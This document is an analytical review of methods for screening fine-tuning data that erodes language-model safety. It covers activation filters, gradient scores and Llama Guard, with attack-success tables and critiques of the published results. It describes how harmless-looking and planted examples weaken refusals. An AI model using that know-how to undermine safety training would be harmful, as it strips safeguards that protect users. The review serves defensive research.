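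Averaging over the response gives every token equal weight. Refusals usually happen in the first few tokens, but an eager ten-token opening makes up half of a 20-token response and only a thirtieth of a 300-token one. Length alone can also change the average. Suppose the first ten tokens of every response have a projection of 0 onto the compliance direction and all later tokens have a projection of 2. A 10-token response then averages 0, a 20-token response averages 1, and a 100-token response averages 1.8. The longest response ranks as the riskiest even though all three follow the same pattern. This may be one reason the compliance-shift filter's highest-scored examples are so long.

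Zhang and colleagues choose the layer for the compliance-shift filter using the last token of the response, but they don't use that token for scoring. The layer that best separates compliance from refusal there may not be the best one for the average, or for a token before the response begins. They could also have computed the variance ratio from the averages with almost no extra work.

### Comparisons between positions

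SAFT uses activations from the start of the response because Choi and colleagues found better separation between harmful and harmless examples there than at the end, though they give no figures for the difference. Their result concerns examples labelled for harm in BeaverTails, where the request alone often reveals the label. It therefore does not show that the start is a better place to look for examples that degrade safety.

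The masking version of Wu and colleagues' filter calculates half the change in the risk score at each token and scores each segment by the largest of these values. Wu and colleagues also tried the sum and the mean. The table shows the ASR for each choice after fine-tuning on Dolly, averaged over the four target models.

| Value used for the segment | HEx-PHI | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 22.0% | 33.7% |
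| Sum | 13.5% | 25.9% |
| Largest | 9.5% | 21.7% |

Wu and colleagues argue that the mean dilutes a short risky phrase and that the sum favours long segments. The first point is sound, but the second does not follow from their formula. When the changes in a segment are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves half the difference between the score at the segment's last token and the score just before the segment, regardless of the number of tokens in between. For example, if the score is 0.1 just before a two-token segment, then 0.5 and 0.2 at its two tokens, the changes are 0.2 and −0.15. Their sum is only 0.05, while the largest change is 0.2. Taking the largest change therefore catches a brief rise in risk that the mean and the sum mostly hide.

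Switching from the mean to the largest token value more than halved the attack success rate on HEx-PHI. The size of this effect is surprising because the filter splits responses at spaces and punctuation, so most segments are single words. When a word is a single token, all three methods give it the same value, so the choice of method can matter only for words that the model splits into several tokens. The experiment shows that a filter can be very sensitive to how it combines tokens, but it does not compare the token positions that whole-example filters use.

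Comparing LARF with the compliance-shift filter can't show which token position is better, because their scores also differ in other ways. A fair test would change only the position, keep the score, layer and dataset the same, and fine-tune on the examples that each version ranks highest and lowest.

The best position may also depend on the layer. Arditi and colleagues could try many combinations of position and layer for the refusal direction because they could test each one by steering the model, without training it. For a data filter, testing three positions at each of 32 layers, at both ends of the ranking, would take 192 fine-tuning runs for a single model and dataset. Testing only a few layers around the middle would make the experiment feasible.

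## Activation filters compared with filters that read the text

An operator can also screen fine-tuning data with another model that reads the text, such as a moderation classifier like Llama Guard 3 or a general language model prompted to assess each example. These text filters do not need access to the weights of the model being fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the compliance-shift filter's need for this access is a limitation.

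Both kinds of filter use a model's activations. Llama Guard 3, a text filter, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and computes its verdict from its last layer. It is a separate model trained on many labelled examples, whereas LARF and the compliance-shift filter apply a simple formula and about a hundred reference pairs to the aligned model's own activations.

### Detecting explicitly harmful examples

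A good text filter is hard to beat on explicitly harmful data. In Ham and colleagues' tests with GSM8K, a fine-tuned Llama Guard prevented almost all the damage from harmful examples, and the standard Llama Guard detected JailbreakBench prompts better than the Refusal-Teacher did. But a weak text filter can be almost useless, as was the prompted model that Choi and colleagues compared with SAFT.

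Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, object that moderation classifiers take a lot of computation to train and cover only a fixed list of harms. A classifier might have no category for gender bias, for example, whereas a provider using a similarity score would need only a few examples of it. Their method compares gradients. A later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also applies to hidden states. It introduces Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), which tries to remove the influence of words unrelated to harm.

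Most words in a harmful text are of this kind. Instructions for stealing a car consist largely of words like "the", "then" and "door", and only a few words make them harmful. The paper calls the two groups neutral and critical tokens. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, of which *k* are critical, and write **c** for the average hidden state of the critical tokens and **u** for that of the neutral ones. The average over the whole text is

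$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}=\frac{k}{n}\,\mathbf{c}+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\mathbf{u}$$

When *k* is small, the average lies close to **u**, and a similarity score mostly compares neutral words with neutral words.

In the following example, every critical token has the hidden state (0, 10) and every neutral token has (10, 0). A filter compares two candidates with a known harmful text.

| Text | Critical tokens | Neutral tokens | Average | Similarity to known harmful text | Similarity with neutral tokens at a tenth of their weight |
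| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known harmful text | 2 | 18 | (9, 1) | – | – |
| Harmful candidate | 5 | 5 | (5, 5) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Harmless candidate | 0 | 20 | (10, 0) | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The plain average ranks the harmless candidate as more dangerous because that candidate shares many neutral words with the reference. Giving neutral tokens less weight reverses the order. The weight of one tenth is only for illustration. DRA also aims to reduce the influence of neutral tokens, and it denoises both the training examples and the harmful texts it compares them with.

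In a real model, a hidden state reflects the text before it, so even the word "then" in the middle of instructions for a theft may carry some of the harmful content. Discarding it could remove signal along with noise. LARF avoids averaging by using only the end of the response, but the compliance-shift filter averages over every response token, which could cause the same blurring. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that leaves out neutral tokens.

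According to the ICML paper, DRA filters jailbreak data and detects gender bias significantly better than other similarity methods, and it outperforms the best existing detectors, most of which rely on moderation classifiers. This advantage over text filters may not hold for every dataset. In earlier tests by Pan and colleagues, which used gradients, a moderation classifier called WildGuard was the best detector on XSTest-Response, a set of requests and responses labelled for safety.

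In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then ranked the whole set by similarity to other unsafe examples. One of the ranking methods compared hidden states, and most of the others compared gradients. Text classifiers could match or beat these methods, which is a further reason for caution.

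Finding so few harmful examples is difficult for any filter. If a file contains 100 harmful examples and 10,000 safe ones, a filter that catches 95 of the harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones will flag 295 examples, about two thirds of them safe. An operator comparing filters should therefore look at the share of flags that are correct as well as the share of harmful examples caught.

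In a second version of the test, Jiao and colleagues added refusals of toxic requests to the safe data, as developers often do to keep a model safe. The similarity methods then did substantially worse. This is probably the usual weakness of one-sided scores, since these methods used only unsafe references. Adding refusals to the references might correct it. Without the added refusals, removing the 30 examples that a gradient method called LESS ranked highest improved the model's safety more than filtering with WildGuard did.

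Activations may contain information about harm that current text classifiers don't use. *LLM Safety From Within* describes SIREN, a classifier that combines signals from several internal layers. SIREN substantially outperformed open-source moderation models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. But like those models, it learns from labelled examples. The tests also measured only how well it detects harmful text, not how safe a model is after fine-tuning on the text it lets through. An operator has little reason to replace a good text classifier with a similarity score for familiar kinds of explicit harm, but has more reason to do so when the harm falls outside the classifier's categories.

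### Llama Guard on harmless-looking data

A text filter has much less information for detecting safety-degrading examples than an activation filter does. Llama Guard, used in the ordinary way, would have kept all 100 of the harmless-looking examples that badly damaged safety in Guan and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard a more favorable test by ranking the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by its estimate of the probability that each was unsafe. Even a tiny difference between two examples that Llama Guard considered safe could therefore affect the ranking. They then ran the same selection test as for the activation filters. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 for the 1,000 highest-scored examples, followed by the 1,000 lowest-scored.

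| Model and dataset | Random | Llama Guard 3 | LARF | Compliance-shift filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 36.75% | 43.75% / 18.75% | 50.50% / 1.25% | 63.75% / 1.50% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 37.00% | 82.50% / 66.75% | 81.50% / 9.50% | 91.00% / 2.00% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 26.25% | 40.25% / 18.75% | 38.25% / 0.00% | 47.00% / 0.75% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 21.50% | 40.75% / 55.25% | 82.75% / 5.50% | 84.75% / 3.25% |
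| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26.25% | 44.25% / 27.50% | 45.25% / 0.00% | 45.50% / 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 26.75% | 80.00% / 51.00% | 76.00% / 19.25% | 83.50% / 10.20% |

The examples Llama Guard scored highest did more harm than random ones in every setting, on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and DirectHarm4. They also did more harm than the examples LARF selected in 5 of the 18 comparisons, including all three tests of Qwen2.5 with Dolly. On HarmBench, that model's attack success rate was 83.5% with Llama Guard's selection and 78.5% with LARF's. Llama Guard's selection did more harm than the compliance-shift filter's only once, by less than a percentage point, on HEx-PHI with Qwen2.5 and Alpaca.

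Some of the risk in Dolly evidently shows in the text. Its volunteers wrote about whatever they liked, and a classifier could reasonably rate the question about faking a fever as riskier than one about cats having wings.

Llama Guard fails on the examples it scores lowest, which are the ones a filter keeps. The Dolly examples it rated safest still raised the ASR to between 51% and 67%, compared with 5.5% to 19.25% for LARF and 2% to 10.2% for the compliance-shift filter. With Llama-3.1, Llama Guard's lowest-scored examples did more damage than its highest-scored ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's poor results to training data that does not adequately cover benign text.

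The random baseline in this experiment probably exaggerates Llama Guard's failure by making its lowest-scored Dolly examples appear about twice as damaging as random ones. Li and colleagues measured ASRs of 55.25%, 54.00% and 50.50% for random Dolly examples on the same three models, close to the 66.75%, 55.25% and 51.00% for Llama Guard's lowest-scored ones. The low end of Llama Guard's ranking may contain little information, as one would expect if it assigns nearly all of these examples a probability close to zero.

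A text filter also ranks the data the same way whichever model the operator plans to fine-tune. The same thousand Dolly examples therefore probably produced the ASRs of 82.5% for Llama-3, 80% for Qwen2.5 and only 40.75% for Llama-3.1. LARF and the compliance-shift filter ranked the data separately for each model, and both selected examples that raised Llama-3.1's ASR above 80%. This is some of the best evidence that reading the model's own activations is useful.

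Llama Guard 3 also judged the fine-tuned models' answers in this experiment. If it wrongly classifies a certain style as unsafe, it may select examples in that style for training and then count the resulting answers as harmful. This would tend to make the examples it scored highest appear more harmful than they are, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the activation filters' lead in that comparison. Zhang and colleagues leave Llama Guard out of their removal test, so their results don't directly compare how much safety each filter preserves in normal use.

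Two other projects compare activation-based methods with language models that judge the text, and they reach different conclusions. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model that began to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. In this kind of training, a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the data flagged by a probe of the model's activations reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. The probe outperformed both gradient methods and a language-model judge and, once trained, cost a tenth as much.

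*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, describes an experiment that mixed ordinary data with the kind of narrow bad data that makes a model broadly malicious. There, by contrast, the judge performed best and the probe second best. For most of the other behaviours in the post, no method did better than removing data at random. One of these was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest did not reduce the behaviour.

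The difference may lie in how widely the cause is spread through the data. OLMo's new compliance seems to come largely from identifiable pairs, since swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the flagged pairs reduced it by 78%. In the Alignment Forum experiments, training on a narrow subset such as coding problems could reproduce most general assistant-like behaviours, so removing part of the data left plenty that had the same effect. If the cause of weakened refusals is spread this widely through ordinary instruction data, neither kind of filter can remove it completely.

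### Length and list format as a rival explanation

The examples that LARF ranks as riskiest have features that a program could detect without a language model. For all three models, the responses in the top thousand Alpaca examples were roughly two and a half times as long as the dataset average and were far more likely to be lists. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the other four datasets they examined, which include code, medical questions and mathematics. If these features explain the damage to safety training, a word count and a search for numbered lines could replace the activation filter.

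Response length could be especially important at the low end of the ranking, where the activation filters have their largest lead over Llama Guard, because training on less text may do less damage whatever the text contains. For Llama-3 and Alpaca, LARF's lowest-scored thousand examples contain about 47,000 tokens of response, while its highest-scored thousand contain about 354,000. Each model in the selection test is trained on the same number of examples, but the one given the highest-scored examples is trained on about seven and a half times as much response text.

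Experiments on format by He and colleagues provide a partial control. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca examples chosen only because they asked for lists raised its attack success rate a little under half as much as fine-tuning it on examples chosen by their hidden states.

LARF's selections are some indirect evidence that its score depends on more than surface features. A filter that used only length and format would choose the same examples for every model. LARF chose responses of almost equal average length for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, but far more of the Llama-3.1 selections were lists. The model therefore affects the ranking, but this doesn't show that the model-specific part of the ranking predicts damage.

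Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include a filter based only on length or format among the methods they compare. Testing one would take much less compute than the rest of their experiments. Researchers would fine-tune one model on the longest thousand responses, another on the shortest thousand, and a third on a thousand randomly chosen responses formatted as lists. If the longest responses did as much damage as those with the highest activation scores, an operator could filter that dataset by token count instead of activations.

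A second control would test whether the activation score adds anything to length. Researchers could fit a line that predicts each example's score from the length of its response,

$$\text{score}_i=a+b\,\log(\text{length}_i)+e_i$$

and rank the examples by the remainder *e*<sub>i</sub>, the part that length does not predict. For instance, suppose one example has a score of 0.10 and a long response, for which the line predicts 0.08, while another has a score of 0.06 and a short response, for which it predicts 0.02. The remainders are 0.02 and 0.04. The first example ranks higher by its original score, but the second ranks higher after the adjustment. If training on examples with large remainders still weakened refusals more than training on those with small ones, the score would contain information beyond length. Adding a term for list format would extend the test.

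Such a control would only show whether an operator needs a model's hidden states to find these long responses. It wouldn't show that length is harmless. Li and colleagues suggest that a long response might weaken refusals because of its length, and if so, an operator should want the filter to remove it.

### Testing with an independent text encoder

Hidden states also reflect the subject and wording of an example, which a separate text encoder could measure just as well. A text encoder turns a passage into a vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. An operator could compute LARF's two-sided score from these embeddings instead of the aligned model's hidden states, using the same harmful answers and refusals as references.

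Selecting training examples once with the aligned model's activations and once with text embeddings would show how much the aligned model contributes. If the embeddings found equally damaging examples, the text alone would be enough to identify them, so users of closed models could filter their own data. If the embeddings did much worse, the aligned model's activations would have to contain information that general similarity in meaning doesn't capture.

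Li and colleagues also omit this comparison, as do Zhang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues tested an external text embedding in their 2025 paper, but only for detecting gender bias. The DATE-LM benchmark of Jiao and colleagues includes BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, but does not apply it to toxicity filtering. So there is no direct evidence here on whether simple text similarity could replace the activation scores for finding data that degrades safety.

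The consensus-subspace filter's results hint that much of the signal can be read without access to the model being fine-tuned. The filter scored data using three other language models, and on Dolly it outperformed LARF, which had access to the target model. But all three scoring models had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they are not neutral text encoders. A sharper test would compare the hidden states of an aligned model with those of the same model before safety training. Because the two would have the same size and structure, any difference in results would be easier to attribute to what the model learned about refusing.

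An even simpler control would use an untrained model. *Harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts at different stages of a model's training. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. The post suggests that a few telltale words were probably enough to separate the two groups. Good separation in a model's activations therefore doesn't mean that the model recognises harm. The result concerns explicitly harmful prompts, but an untrained model's score would also be a useful baseline for harmless-looking data.

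### Using both filters

The two filters could work in sequence, with a text filter first removing explicitly harmful examples and an activation filter then ranking the rest. If the activation filter drops a fixed share of the data, this order lets it remove more examples that look harmless but rank as risky. Suppose 600 of 10,000 examples are openly harmful, and the activation filter drops the riskiest fifth. Without a text filter, it drops 2,000 examples, and if these include all 600 openly harmful ones, only 1,400 are harmless-looking. If a text filter has already removed the 600, the activation filter drops a fifth of the remaining 9,400, which is 1,880 harmless-looking examples.

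Dropping only the examples that both filters flag would leave almost all the safety-degrading examples in the file, because the text filter flags few or none of them. Whether dropping the examples that either filter flags improves on the activation filter alone depends on how much their selections overlap. Zhang and colleagues do not report this overlap for Llama Guard and the compliance-shift filter.

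A text filter can also supply the reference examples for a similarity score, which can then find related examples that the filter missed. Pan and colleagues used Llama Guard, followed by human checks, to find unsafe examples, and then compared the rest of the data with them using their gradient method. But if the filter never detects a type of harm, the references will also lack it unless someone adds examples by hand.

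### Explaining a removal to a reviewer

Reviewers of the removed data can usually check a text filter's decisions more easily than an activation filter's. A moderation classifier can name the category of harm, and a prompted language model can write a reason, although that reason may not describe how it reached its verdict. The reviewer can then compare the category or reason with the words of the example. In the list of tips on making a small kitchen feel larger, a reviewer would find no words that explain its removal.

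A reviewer can learn very little from a two-sided score of 0.043 alone, while a score based on a persona vector at least comes with the name of a trait. For LARF, the operator could also show the harmful reference examples closest to the one removed. For the compliance-shift filter, the operator could show the training response next to the model's own answer, so the reviewer could see whether the example would turn a refusal or a cautious reply into eager compliance. That requires generating the model's answer, which the filter's usual shortcut avoids.

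Other methods look for the reason in the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* uses hidden states and their gradients to trace an undesirable output to training examples and phrases. Kowal and colleagues group training examples with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. Their groups have coherent themes, whereas ordinary influence functions often single out irrelevant tokens. A theme may be more useful to a reviewer than a highlighted phrase, since the phrases that the consensus-subspace filter masks can be as uninformative as a list of surnames.

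All these explanations concern the score, and a reviewer can't tell from reading a harmless-looking example whether the score is right. A reviewer who restored every example that seemed innocent would reverse much of the filtering. Reviewers could make better decisions about groups of examples, because they can test a group's effect by experiment. For instance, Goodfire used its probe to identify the data sources that contributed disproportionately to OLMo's harmful compliance, and leaving out those sources reduced the behaviour by 84%.

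## What happens to safety after the flagged examples are removed

An activation filter can rank examples correctly and still leave the fine-tuned model unsafe. In selection tests, the thousand examples that LARF or the compliance-shift filter scores highest do far more damage to safety than the thousand it scores lowest. Removing the highest-scored examples will keep the model safe only if they cause most of the damage in the full dataset, and selection tests don't measure how much damage the remaining examples would do.

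Suppose a filter drops a fifth of the data, and each dropped example does on average *k* times as much damage as each example that stays. If damage simply adds up, the share of it that the filter removes is

$$\frac{0.2k}{0.2k+0.8}$$

If the dropped examples are 3 times as damaging as the others, the filter removes 43% of the damage, and if they are 10 times as damaging, it removes 71%. They would have to be 36 times as damaging for the filter to remove 90%.

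Removal can be even less effective because damage isn't proportional to the number of harmful examples. In tests by Qi and colleagues, ten openly harmful examples did almost as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as a hundred, so a filter that caught 90 of the hundred would have reduced the damage by only about three percentage points.

Llama-3 was far less safe after training on the 8,000 Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues kept after filtering than after training on only the 1,000 lowest-scored ones. The larger set includes thousands of middle-ranked examples that are in neither the highest-scored nor the lowest-scored group of the selection test, and training on it takes eight times as many updates. The results don't show which difference matters more.

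### Removing a fifth of Alpaca or Dolly

To test removal, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, dropped the 2,000 with the highest scores from each, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, and its last column gives the share of the rise in ASR that the compliance-shift filter prevented. For example, unfiltered fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-3.1's ASR by 50.75 points, and the filter prevented 29.25 points of that rise, or 58%.

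| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF | Compliance-shift filter | Share of rise prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% | 48% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% | 29% |
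| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% | 39% |

Both filters helped in every setting, but only Llama-3 with Alpaca ended near its original level of safety, and it had lost little safety even without filtering. In the other five settings, the ASR after compliance-shift filtering was still about three to five times its level before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, citing the 60% for Llama-3 with Dolly.

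Each model kept more of its safety with Alpaca than with Dolly, so the damage may be spread more evenly across Dolly's examples. This fits the five-group test of LARF's ranking, where the second group of Dolly examples did roughly as much damage as the first in two of the three models. But the spread depends on more than the dataset, because the consensus-subspace filter also removed a fifth of Alpaca and Dolly and cut the average ASR of four other models from 48.0% to 15.1%.

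If 1,000 Dolly examples are enough to teach the task, choosing them at random might protect the model about as well as the filter did, without any scoring. When Li and colleagues trained the same three models on 1,000 random Dolly examples with similar settings, the ASR was between 50.5% and 55.25%, compared with between 47% and 60% for the filtered sets of 8,000.

The removal test also doesn't measure how well the filtered models perform their task. This matters especially for the compliance-shift filter, because many of its highest-scored Dolly examples are brainstorming and open questions. Removing the top fifth could leave a model with much less practice at open-ended answers, which may be what the user wanted it to learn.

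### Removing a fifth of code, medical and maths data

Li and colleagues ran their removal test on more specialised data. They took 10,000 examples each from Magicoder (programming), PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and MetaMath (maths problems), and dropped the 2,000 that LARF scored highest. They compared this with dropping 2,000 at random, a control that the compliance-shift test lacks. GPT-4o graded the answers to DirectHarm4 from 1 to 5, and the ASR below is the share that got a 5.

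| Model and dataset | Random removal | LARF | SEAL | Gradient matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, code | 28.00% | 22.00% | 31.00% | 25.25% |
| Llama-3, medical | 29.25% | 28.75% | 27.75% | 32.75% |
| Llama-3, maths | 18.75% | 18.00% | 19.50% | 18.00% |
| Llama-3.1, code | 14.50% | 10.25% | 11.00% | 10.75% |
| Llama-3.1, medical | 11.00% | 10.25% | 18.00% | 20.50% |
| Llama-3.1, maths | 14.50% | 14.50% | 15.75% | 16.50% |
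| Qwen2.5, code | 37.50% | 31.50% | 35.50% | 33.25% |
| Qwen2.5, medical | 25.75% | 20.50% | 23.00% | 22.50% |
| Qwen2.5, maths | 26.25% | 25.50% | 25.50% | 25.50% |

LARF's advantage over random removal ranges from 0 to 6 points and averages 2.7. DirectHarm4 has 400 requests, so a gain of 0.75 points means three fewer harmful answers, which could easily be chance. The ASR of Llama-3.1 on maths did not change, although Li and colleagues write that LARF lowered both the average grade and the ASR for every model and dataset.

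The safety gains were largest for code and negligible for maths. The format of the responses might explain some of this. Of the thousand examples in each dataset that LARF ranked riskiest for Llama-3, 602 had point-by-point responses in the code data, compared with 28 in the maths data and 3 in the medical data. If this format causes much of the harm to safety, the filter had little to remove from the maths and medical data. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 gained 5.25 points on the medical data, where its riskiest thousand also contained only three point-by-point responses.

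These figures are much lower than those for Alpaca and Dolly, perhaps partly because the training was gentler. Li and colleagues applied LoRA to all the linear layers in their selection test, but in the removal test they applied it only to the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the attention module draws on. They don't report the ASR without removal, or the ASR before fine-tuning under the same judge, so readers can't calculate what share of the damage LARF prevented.

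Removing examples with LARF affected task performance about as much as removing them at random. Scores on tests of coding, medical questions and maths were between 0.5 points lower and 0.7 points higher with LARF. This comparison doesn't measure how much performance the model loses by training on 8,000 examples instead of 10,000.

Li and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with larger models. Compared with random removal, LARF lowered the ASR from 56.50% to 55.75% for Llama-3-70B, from 36.50% to 36.00% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 26.25% to 20.25% for Qwen2.5-72B. Only the last is a clear gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

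### How far to trust the published tables

Some results in the compliance-shift paper are probably copying errors. In the removal test on Dolly, GradSafe has the same figures for Llama-3 as for Qwen2.5: 74.25% on DirectHarm4, 81.50% on HarmBench and 67.59% on HEx-PHI. The figures for Llama-3 filtered by gradient matching are also identical to those for Qwen2.5 with no filter, at 78.50%, 83.50% and 76.21%. Two models are very unlikely to match on all three tests by chance. If the error is in the unfiltered Qwen2.5 row, the 39% in the first table of this section has no reliable baseline.

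The random baseline also looks wrong. On HEx-PHI, Zhang and colleagues report identical attack success rates after training on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca and 1,000 from Dolly, for each of the three models (9.66%, 5.17% and 9.31%). Li and colleagues found Dolly far more damaging, with rates of 29% to 32% on the same test. An error in Zhang and colleagues' random Dolly results would explain why the two papers disagree so widely about how much filters improve on random selection.

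Some of the reported figures have smaller problems. DirectHarm4 has 400 requests, so the ASR from a single run must be a multiple of 0.25%, but the compliance-shift paper gives one result as 10.20%. The random baselines on DirectHarm4 in both papers are all multiples of 0.25%, although Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe them as averages over three runs or draws. An average of three such figures would be a multiple of 0.25% only about a third of the time. Rounding might explain this, or the figures may come from single runs, which would make them less reliable than they appear.

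SEAL's results in the removal tests are also weak evidence, because both papers' selection tests give largely the same figures for its highest-scored and lowest-scored data.

In the paper on the consensus-subspace filter, Wu and colleagues measured general usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers. Their filter lowered this score by 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, while random removal lowered it by 1.6 or 1.7 points in all eight. Such uniform drops are odd, because separate training runs on models from 4 to 27 billion parameters would normally vary more, even after averaging. The claim that the filter barely reduces usefulness therefore needs an independent check.

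The main finding still holds that removal helps but often leaves much of the damage. LARF reduced the ASR in three separate papers, and the copying errors in the rows for competing methods don't affect that result. The ranking of the filters is less certain. The compliance-shift filter beat LARF in all 18 comparisons in the removal test, but these come from only six pairs of fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and the lead on DirectHarm4 was sometimes as small as 0.75 points.

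### Choosing how much to remove

Removing a fifth of the data is a convention. Li and colleagues took the figure from SEAL, and Zhang and colleagues took it from both SEAL and Li and colleagues. Their results give little reason to think it suits every dataset, since removing a fifth prevented 86% of the rise in one setting and 29% in another. Choosing a share based on evidence would require removing, say, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the data, with random removal as a control at each level, to see where safety recovers and where task performance begins to fall.

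A filter can also adjust the cut to each dataset. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, describe such a method, which scores examples by their gradients instead of their activations. Ideally, an example's score would be the difference in safety between a model fine-tuned without it and a model fine-tuned with it. Computing this would take a separate fine-tuning run for every example, so they approximate it at the aligned model's original weights θ₀:

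$$\text{score}(x)=g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,x)\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

Here *L* is the training loss on example *x*, and *g* is the transformation the training algorithm applies to a gradient before using it. *S* measures how inclined the model is to refuse one harmful test request, calculated as its raw score for "I" as the first word of the answer (as in "I cannot help") minus its raw score for "Sure". Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the output of *g*, so a positive product means that a step on *x* lowers *S* and makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I".

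A single test request seems to be enough to compute the scores. Hu and colleagues computed them with each of ten requests, and the scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. But the starting model must still be aligned. When they used a model already fine-tuned on harmful data, the filter no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones.

The provider first fine-tunes on the whole file and tests the result. If the model is safe enough, the provider releases it and removes nothing. Otherwise, GradShield scores every example and compares how well one bell curve and two bell curves fit the scores. If two curves fit much better, there is probably a separate harmful group, and GradShield sets the removal threshold at the top of the lower group. If one curve is adequate, it sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean.

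The provider then fine-tunes the original model again on the remaining examples. If the new model is still unsafe, GradShield lowers the threshold and repeats the process. If the model is safe but performs poorly on the task, GradShield raises the threshold. After a set number of failed attempts, the provider rejects the file.

This can remove a very different number of examples than cutting a fixed fifth. If the scores of 10,000 ordinary examples are normally distributed, about 2.3% lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the first cut would remove about 230 examples instead of 2,000. If a tenth of the file forms a distinct harmful group, the first cut would remove roughly that tenth. The procedure doesn't depend on gradients, so an operator could also use it with LARF's scores or the compliance shift.

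Hu and colleagues tested GradShield mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using files of 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 planted ones. The ordinary examples in the table are dialogue summaries. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers to 100 AdvBench requests that contain no refusal phrase.

| Planted examples | No filter | Llama Guard | GradShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions with harmful answers | 98% | 7% | 1% |
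| Toxic conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Obedient-agent conversations | 75% | 53% | 1% |

The last row is the most impressive because its conversations contain nothing openly harmful. GradShield also kept the ASR at 5% or less when the ordinary examples were news items, maths problems or science questions.

Some results don't meet the abstract's claim that the ASR is consistently below 6%. The ASR was exactly 6% for the red-teaming data. When half the examples in a file were harmful, it was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after a second. When 90% were harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds.

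These results can't show whether gradients or activations make the better filter, because Hu and colleagues compare GradShield with text filters, SEAL and methods that change the training or the weights, but not with any activation filter. Their files also contain planted data that differ sharply from the rest, and finding such data is much easier than ranking the examples within Dolly. They treat Alpaca as harmless, but fine-tuning on it weakens refusals. They scored some of its examples but did not test the filter by fine-tuning a model on Alpaca, and a low average score for the whole dataset doesn't show that GradShield could find the examples that weaken refusals.

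Using scores for single examples to choose a large group is also difficult because the effect of removing one example depends on what else is in the file. If 100 harmful examples have already pushed a model's attack success rate to 98%, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing all of them changes a great deal. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring examples at the model's original weights, before this saturation occurs. But they still have to retrain the model to find out what removing the whole group does, and so would the operator of an activation filter.

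### What filtering costs to compute

The filter timings below come from three papers with different data, models and processors, so they cannot be compared across columns. Within each column, the activation filters are the fastest.

| Method | Alpaca, Llama-3.1 (Li et al.) | 10,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3 (Zhang et al.) | About 14,000 Dolly examples, for Gemma-2-27B (Wu et al.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
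| LARF | 0.5 hours, 1 processor | 0.17 hours, 1 processor | 2.2 hours |
| Compliance-shift filter | – | 0.5 hours, 1 processor | – |
| Consensus-subspace filter | – | – | 1.1 hours |
| Gradient matching | 3 hours, 4 processors | 3.5 hours, 1 processor | 8.4 hours |
| GradSafe | 5.3 hours, 1 processor | 6.5 hours, 1 processor | – |
| SEAL | 6 hours, 8 processors | 40 hours, 2 processors | 13.9 hours |

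The consensus-subspace filter beats LARF in the last column even though it runs three models, and its peak memory use is lower (47.9 GB compared with 65 GB). Much of this advantage comes from model size, since LARF ran on Gemma-2-27B itself, while the filter's three scoring models total about 22 billion parameters. If LARF ran on a single 8-billion-parameter model, as it does in the other two columns, it would probably use fewer resources than the filter.

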